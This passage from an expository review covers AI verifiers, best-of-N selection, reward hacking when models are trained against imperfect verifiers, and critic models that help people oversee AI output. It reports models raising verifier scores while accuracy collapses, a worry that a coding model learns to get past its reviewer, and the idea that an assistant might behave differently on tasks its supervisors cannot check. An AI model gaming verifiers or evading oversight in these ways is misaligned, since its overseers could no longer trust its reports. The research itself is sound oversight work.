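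The false acceptance rate also changes with the model being checked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, and advises developers to remeasure a verifier's error rates whenever they change the model. Results in *Hard2Verify* fit this, since all three verifiers caught a larger share of Claude Sonnet 4's errors than of the two stronger solvers' errors. A stronger model may still be the better choice because fewer of its solutions are wrong. If p rises from 10% to 50% while f doubles to 0.2, the share of accepted solutions that are right rises from 50% to 82%.

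Even marking with an answer key produces false positives, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of final answers with manual marking of whole solutions. Automatic marking gave higher scores however many solutions the model sampled, and, as in ProcessBench, false positives were more common on harder problems. Some of the improvement that developers measure with an answer key therefore comes from solutions that have the right answer but wrong reasoning.

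### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N ranks solutions by score, so it can do better than picking an accepted solution at random. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculated how much an imperfect score helps in an idealized case. Each solution has a true quality G and a score P, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

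G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of the quality that the score doesn't reflect. Choosing the solution with the highest P reveals nothing about its Z, which still averages 0. So

expected quality of the chosen solution = ρ × expected highest score

A verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains half as much as a perfect verifier, which has ρ = 1. With four solutions, the expected highest score is about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the perfect verifier improves quality by that amount and the imperfect one by about 0.5 standard deviations. The imperfect verifier needs about 32 solutions to match the perfect verifier's gain from four, because the expected highest score grows more slowly as the number of solutions increases.

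In this model, extra solutions always help a little, but real verifiers can do worse than it predicts. Reddy and Karmakar trained simple verifiers to score short programs, then compared their choices with the results of running the programs. In one test, the true quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen sharply at 2,048, although the verifier's score kept rising. In a larger test, quality levelled off instead. With 4,096 candidates, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect verifier would have, well below the predicted half.

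For language models acting as judges, the formula erred in the opposite direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored programs without running them, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, but its choices among 32 programs achieved about 74% of what a perfect verifier would have achieved. This can happen because best-of-N depends only on which program ranks first, not on how closely the scores and test results fit a straight line, which is what correlation measures. A version of the formula based on rankings predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

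Haiku still got worse as it chose among more programs. On one set of problems, it achieved 84% of the possible quality when choosing between two programs and 73% when choosing among 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, showed no significant decline. A larger pool is more likely to contain a program that the judge badly overrates, and best-of-N is likely to pick it. This can happen even when, as here, nobody designed the programs to mislead a judge.

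### Training against a verifier

In best-of-N, the model that writes the solutions stays the same. In training, the model shifts towards whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier gives 1 for each solution it accepts and 0 for the rest, the average reward is

pt + (1 − p)f

If a model earns a reward of 1 when the verifier passes its solution and 0 otherwise, its average reward is pt + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of problems it solves correctly, t is the share of correct solutions the verifier passes, and f is the share of wrong solutions the verifier passes. Training can raise this average by increasing p or f. Suppose p is 0.5, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1 at the start, which gives an average reward of 0.50. If p falls to 0.3 and f rises to 0.9 while t stays the same, the average reward rises to 0.90 even though the model solves fewer problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they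 can't detect it from the reward alone.

With safeguards, a generative step verifier can still provide a good reward for training. *ScalePRM* trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using the verifiers described earlier, which had learned from majority votes among a model's checks. The reward depended only on the verifier's verdict on the whole solution. The table gives the mathematics model's average accuracy on six problem sets.

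| Source of reward | Verifier's ProcessBench score | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5 |
| Answer key | – | 43.9 |
| Verifier that writes only verdicts | 67.5 | 44.1 |
| Verifier that writes reasons first | 65.7 | 47.4 |

The verifier that wrote reasons was slightly worse at locating errors but provided a better reward. Its reward was even better than the answer key's, perhaps because it could reject some right answers that came from bad reasoning, although the experiment didn't test this. The lead over the answer key is also uncertain because some of the problem sets are small, and it was only one question on each of two 30-question AIME competitions.

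Without strict limits on the format of a solution, the same kind of training pushed the reward to its maximum while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward to any solution that broke the format rules. In another run, they added the share of steps marked correct to the reward. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy ended up lower than when the reward used the verdict alone. They also tried rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer. This worked about as well as using the answer key at first, then collapsed after 150 rounds as the model settled on identical wrong answers.

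In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace part of the danger of step rewards to the way reinforcement learning combines them. Each step normally gets credit for its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1. The first step then gets a credit of 1.1, so training makes that step more likely even though the solution contains a serious error. Cheng and colleagues used the lowest score instead of the sum, which gives the first step a credit of −0.6. High scores elsewhere then can't make up for a bad step, and extra steps can't raise the credit.

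Both methods used a step scorer trained on PRM800K. When training used the sum of the step scores, it collapsed after 25 rounds, and the model was soon worse than before training. When it used the lowest step score, training stayed stable for over 200 rounds and raised average accuracy on five problem sets from 39.5% to 49.3%, about the same as training with an answer key (48.3%).

Scoring by the worst step only delayed the drop in accuracy. By round 270, the verifier's reward was rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that relied on the verifier alone. The reported accuracies come from the best saved version of each model, which a developer without an answer key would have had trouble identifying.

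Adding outcome checks made training more stable. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for a tenth of the problems and used the step scorer on all of them, which raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the extra gain came from one small competition, and the average over the other four sets rose by only 0.6 points. Two other models also improved, by 2 and 3 points. The combination can still fail if the rewards are weighted wrongly. When the team doubled the step rewards, one run collapsed within five updates of the first warning sign, so occasional monitoring could easily have missed the sign.

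Another remedy is to retrain the verifier as the model changes. Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed verifier and saw its true reward, measured by running its programs, fall by 90% while the verifier's score rose. In a second training run, they executed 10% of the programs and used the results to update the verifier. The true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed verifier. Updating the verifier the same number of times with a language model's judgments produced a lower true reward, so the improvement depended on real test results and not just on frequent updates.

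Choosing retraining examples from the solutions that the verifier currently ranks highest often helps, since its most harmful mistakes are among them. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, 150 labels chosen this way helped more than 1,500 chosen at random. The advantage disappeared on real code when the verifier was very weak, because its top choices were little better than random. Rescaling the scores to match the true average doesn't help, since the same solution still ranks first.

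### Which mistakes cost more

Accepting a wrong step usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the model can try again after a rejection but builds on any error the verifier accepts. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of verifiers that treats the two mistakes separately.

In one theoretical setting, a verifier learns from a stream of reasoning chains. For each chain, it names the first wrong step or approves the whole chain, and an expert then gives the correct verdict. The verifier starts with n possible rules for judging steps, one of which is perfect, and crosses off rules that turn out to be wrong. If missing an error and flagging a correct step count equally as mistakes, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂ n mistakes.

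A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. A false rejection may then eliminate only a single rule, so in the worst case, the verifier makes n − 1 mistakes before it finds the perfect one. Balcan and colleagues studied what happens between these extremes, when the verifier may make a limited number of false acceptances. For 1,024 rules, their general bounds give

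| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Allowing one false acceptance can prevent hundreds of false rejections. The exact trade-off depends on the rules in the list. Balcan and colleagues define a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the best possible result for any list.

They also prove that a good verifier can turn a weak solver into a strong one. Suppose a model writes a correct next step 30% of the time and a solution needs ten steps. Without a verifier, it gets all ten right about 6 times in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries at each step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. This assumes that any correct partial solution can be finished, so the verifier has to reject dead ends as well as false statements. If the model runs out of tries at a step,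 the system answers "I don't know".

The formula for accepted solutions also applies to each step, and shows what happens when the verifier is imperfect. The figures below assume that the model can keep trying until the verifier accepts a step:

| Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | All ten accepted steps right | Average tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 77% | 3.6 |
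| 50% | 1% | 63% | 6.4 |

The verifier in the last row rejects half of all right steps, yet its solutions are correct six times as often as those in the first row. It needs roughly twice as many tries, which is often worthwhile. In the theory, too, false acceptances alone determine how often the system gives a wrong solution, while false rejections mainly make it answer "I don't know" more often. Requiring several checks to all accept is one way to reduce false acceptances while allowing more false rejections.

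False rejections can still cause harm indirectly, because a model may start proposing errors that the verifier has never seen after a step is rejected. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on examples from a perfect verifier can fail on these errors. A perfect verifier never rejects a right step, so its examples don't show what the model does after a false rejection. The verifier being trained needs corrections on the chains that result from its own mistakes. This supports retraining on current outputs, although their theory of improving a solver doesn't cover a solver that is being trained against the verifier.

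The theory also relies on an expert, or a complete set of correct solutions, to reveal the verifier's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite can partly do this. In other fields, people have to find the mistakes, including any that the verifier has approved.

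## Critiques written for people to read

A verifier's critiques help oversight only if people who read them find faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this mostly with critic models trained to write for a reader, and mostly on summaries and code. Experiments on mathematical reasoning are newer and smaller.

### Planting flaws to see who finds them

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the basic argument for writing critiques for people to read, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. A programmer may read a large program for days without noticing a bug. If a model names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the programmer can check the claim by running the program on that input.

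This argument is hard to test because people need the most help on tasks they can't judge, and on those tasks nobody knows which flaws the reviewers missed. Leike recommended a randomized trial in which the researcher plants a known flaw in a real answer. Reviewers then get either the original or the flawed version, with or without help, and the researcher counts how often they find the flaw.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had already run a trial of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

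Reviewers in the trial listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Reviewers with critiques listed about 50% more faults than reviewers working alone. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and took only slightly longer.

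A longer list could just mean that reviewers had accepted bad critiques, so the planted flaws are better evidence. Reviewers found them 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws also judged everything else the reviewers listed. They considered 71% of the faults valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. The number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but going by these percentages, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

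The critiques helped people catch real faults, though reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Summaries are fairly easy to check, and reviewers needed ten minutes at most. Assisted reviewers took most of the faults they listed directly from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. The trial had no group that saw only a warning that the summary was flawed, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

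### What a model can recognize but not explain

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model produces good answers, recognizes bad ones, and explains what is wrong with them. They measured production by the average quality of a single summary. For recognition, the model wrote two summaries and picked the one it considered less likely to contain a flaw. For explanation, it wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged how serious each critique was, counting invalid ones as harmless. They then chose the summary with the less serious critique.

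If a model picks better summaries by judging them directly than by writing critiques, it has information about their quality that its critiques don't convey. The researchers found this gap for summaries and for a logic task, and saw no sign that it shrank in larger models for summaries. On addition and reading comprehension, critiques worked better than direct judgment.

Such a gap makes critiques less useful to readers, because the model may detect that its own answer is bad but write nothing that would lead a person to reject it. The person could use the model's verdict instead, but would have to take it on trust. The gap can also have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize a contributor's writing style and predict that the summary has faults without having found any.

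GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap in *AdvancedMathBench*, where it sometimes rejected an invalid proof without accurately explaining the flaw.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to programming questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 model that quotes parts of an answer and comments on each one. It reviews code rather than reasoning steps, but its comments on quoted lines look much like critiques of steps.

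To make the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractors then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own descriptions. Since they had planted the bug, they could easily tell which critiques identified it.

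A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT's reward therefore depended on what a reader thought of the whole critique, whereas most step verifiers are rewarded only for the verdict.

A critic can learn to recognize signs that code was edited rather than the bugs themselves, a problem an audience member raised at Leike's talk. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training classifiers to detect altered code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the edits left no obvious signs. The critics could also explain bugs that even the largest classifier missed. In the 10% of cases where that classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

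CriticGPT also uses a search that controls how many problems it reports. The software makes the model start a comment by quoting some code, samples four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model add another quotation and comment to each, and continues for four rounds. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which it selects the one with the highest

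score = reward + k × number of comments

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 2.0, one with four comments has a reward of 1.5, and each comment adds k to the score. With k = 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher (2.2 to 1.9), but with k = 0.5, the longer one does (3.5 to 3.0). A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing k, without retraining the model, but they didn't know which setting would be best for the people who label training data.

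### People, CriticGPT and both together

The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. For naturally occurring bugs, other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time, and they preferred the critique of a person working with CriticGPT to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) summarized the second result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time, but the figure measures how often the contractors preferred a critique rather than how accurate it was.

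People working with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing false claims. People working alone invented the fewest bugs, people working with CriticGPT invented more, and CriticGPT alone invented more still. CriticGPT invented fewer than an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to review code, but McAleese and colleagues still described the rate as quite high. OpenAI acknowledged that invented bugs sometimes led its contractors to mislabel answers.

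Each assisted review started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, so a contractor who changed nothing would have scored as well as the model. These results therefore don't show that the contractors got better at finding problems themselves.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

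McAleese and colleagues also ran a harder test, with an objective right answer, in which critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help contractors significantly. The contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that didn't, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave contractors only one critique of each solution, and the critic couldn't spot such subtle bugs. This test is more like checking hard mathematics than the others are, because the reviewer has to judge correctness and the critic may be no better at that than the reviewer.

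### When a comment is worth making

By 2025, OpenAI was using a newer review model on real software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which reads the whole codebase and can run code before it comments on a proposed change. Its developers put precision, the share of comments that are right, ahead of recall, the share of real bugs that it reports, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

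Their rule for posting a comment weighs its expected benefit against its expected cost. If P is the chance that the comment is right, the benefit is

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

and the reviewer should comment only if this is above zero. Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment breaks even when

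60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) = 0, so P = 15/70, or about 21%

With these costs, a comment is worth making even if it is probably wrong. The threshold changes quickly with the costs:

| Minutes saved by a correct comment | Minutes to check it | Extra minutes lost to a false alarm | Break-even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | 100% |
| 480 | 60 | 10 | 14% |

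In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz described several comments that seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of checking. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to assess the comments also struggled when the code wasn't their own. Comments are therefore most useful when they name a serious problem and give the reader a quick way to confirm it.

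The rule compares posting a comment with staying silent, so it doesn't count the harm from bugs the reviewer never notices. It also doesn't account for people reading the code less carefully, as they may when the reviewer posts nothing.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that people read the comments and often find them worth acting on, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an author may follow a mistaken comment or postpone a correct one, and the coding model often helped make the change. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer code changes needed later bug fixes, which would be more direct evidence of better oversight, but they had no comparison group.

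The reviewer was less useful on code that a model had written. Authors acted on 46% of comments on changes generated entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, compared with 53% on changes by people. In a separate test, the team varied how much computation the reviewer could use to find bugs that people had already confirmed. With less computation, its recall fell on both kinds of code, but it fell faster on Codex's. Because the test used only known bugs, it gives little evidence about bugs that everyone had missed.

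The two results may have different causes. Code authors may care less about polishing generated code, or the comments on it may be worse. Bugs in generated code may also be harder for this reviewer to find, because the reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code overall, but they watch for signs that Codex is learning to write code that gets past the reviewer.

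They call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. The reviewer checks all of OpenAI's internal code changes, so a type of bug it consistently misses could spread widely if programmers stop checking the code themselves.

### Whether one verifier can do both jobs

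Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't give people the same verifier they use as a training reward. In training, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the verifier can be over-sensitive, and it can use extra information about the task. A verifier that reviews code for people has to infer what the programmer intended, often from incomplete instructions, and keep the programmer's trust. If one verifier does both jobs, a coding model trained to score well with it may pick up habits that annoy users, such as excessive caution.

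They don't report an experiment that compares one verifier with two, but the theory of Balcan and colleagues supports part of the argument, since false rejections do a solver relatively little harm. They harm a reader much more. Suppose a reasoning chain has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A verifier that catches 90% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of correct ones will flag, on average, 0.9 wrong steps and about 2 correct ones. A search can discard the wrongly flagged steps and try again, but for a person reading the critiques, more than two thirds of the warnings would be false.

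A step verifier gives each step a score, so one verifier could handle that difference with two thresholds. For example, a developer could have a search reject every step that scores below 0.9 and show a reader only those below 0.2. This works less well when scores cluster near 0 and 1.

Critiques that work well for scoring may not work well as explanations for people. Averaging over 32 critiques can give a good score even when the critiques contradict one another, but a reader needs one explanation and a reason to believe it. Training a verifier on verdicts alone doesn't teach it to write for people.

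DeepSeek's proof verifier, which learned from rewards for both its scores and its critiques, is evidence that one model can do more than OpenAI suggests. Checking mathematics also avoids some of the difficulties of code review, because a well-written problem specifies what the solver has to do. So OpenAI's warning applies best to step verifiers trained only on verdicts. A verifier trained on both verdicts and critiques might serve both purposes if readers find its critiques useful.

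### Readers who check reasoning

In some experiments, people have judged answers or reasoning with a model's help. None of the experiments covered here compared a group given critiques from a trained generative step verifier with a group that worked without them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with different amounts of help from two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The questions came from a Chinese university entrance exam in mathematics and a test for students of English. The models wrote answers, critiques comparing those answers, and then critiques of the critiques. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

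| What people saw | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Two answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Answers and critiques | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Answers, critiques, and critiques of those | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. In mathematics, critiques from the larger model added 1.6 points, or one question in 64, and the next level of critiques lowered the score by more than that. Wen and colleagues consider the results encouraging because people with help often outperformed the models. But the effect of the critiques themselves is small and inconsistent, and these models had no special training in writing them.

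Help from a model can also make people less accurate when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with the help of a fact-checking model. Those who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided reviewers on the claims the model had misjudged. The study concludes that people tended to over-rely on the judgment when the model also gave a confidence score or its evidence and reasoning. A step verifier normally gives a critique with its verdict, so its readers may over-rely on the verdict too.

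In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a possible remedy. They recruited 192 people to discuss hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly, and told participants it was right most of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

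The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Some of that advantage could have come from a simple strategy, in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Success with this strategy is little evidence that people can evaluate the model's reasoning, and the strategy will help less as models come to know nearly everything their reviewers know.

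*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, the tool most like a step verifier. It splits a reasoning chain into sentences, looks up factual claims on the web, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from earlier statements. It marks suspected errors in red, and readers can click on one to see the evidence and trace the error's effect on later steps. In one case, a mathematics student followed the red links back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

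On 13 long chains, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its warnings were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its warnings were right. The team preferred high recall because a reader can dismiss a false warning more easily than search a long chain for a missed error. Under OpenAI's rule, ReasonDiag's warnings are worth reading if a real error would waste an hour of the reader's time. If it would waste only 20 minutes, more than 50% of the warnings would have to be right for them to be worth reading.

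Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. The trial had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors they found. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) shows why such ratings are weak evidence. In that study, 50 participants looked for planted errors in reasoning set out in six formats. They most often chose a breakdown into subproblems as the best format for pinpointing errors. Yet they located slightly fewer real errors with it than with plain step-by-step reasoning, and they reported errors in 20.8% of correct chains, compared with 7.7%.

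Clearer presentation can help people check reasoning even without a critique. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to grade-school problems, many of which contained planted errors. Their accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps, and they took about seven seconds less per problem with the diagram. A fair test of step critiques would need to present the reasoning the same way to every group, or the benefit of a better layout could be mistaken for the benefit of a better critique.

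Such a test could use the expert-labelled solutions in *Hard2Verify*. One group of readers would see a verifier's critiques, another would see only its verdicts, and a third would see neither.

### Whether anyone reads the check

The best argument for using critiques in oversight is that people will soon have no practical alternative. Models write more code and mathematics than people can read, and a reviewer who knows where to look can cover far more of it. Leike hoped that machines would eventually do the mental work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on deciding what they want. OpenAI's reviewer shows that people will read and act on critiques that are short, usually useful and part of work they already do.

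Most step verifiers don't meet those conditions. A 5,000-token check from ThinkPRM takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and eight parallel checks would take two hours. Reading even one would raise the break-even point in OpenAI's example from 21% to 36%. A person could read only the passage about the rejected step, but that wouldn't help them find errors in steps the verifier approved.

Common benchmarks give developers little reason to train critics to write for readers. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask their critic for a critique of each step, but its score depends only on the step number it puts in a box at the end. Developers can improve such scores without learning whether people could use the critiques.

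Better-written critiques can't solve the problem of trust that comes with harder tasks. Leike proposed using assistants to help people evaluate other assistants, but warned that people would find it harder and harder to know when to trust them. An assistant might also recognize which tasks its supervisors can't check and behave differently on those. Planted flaws can test a critic only on flaws that someone knew how to plant, so they can't show how it behaves on flaws that no one would recognize.
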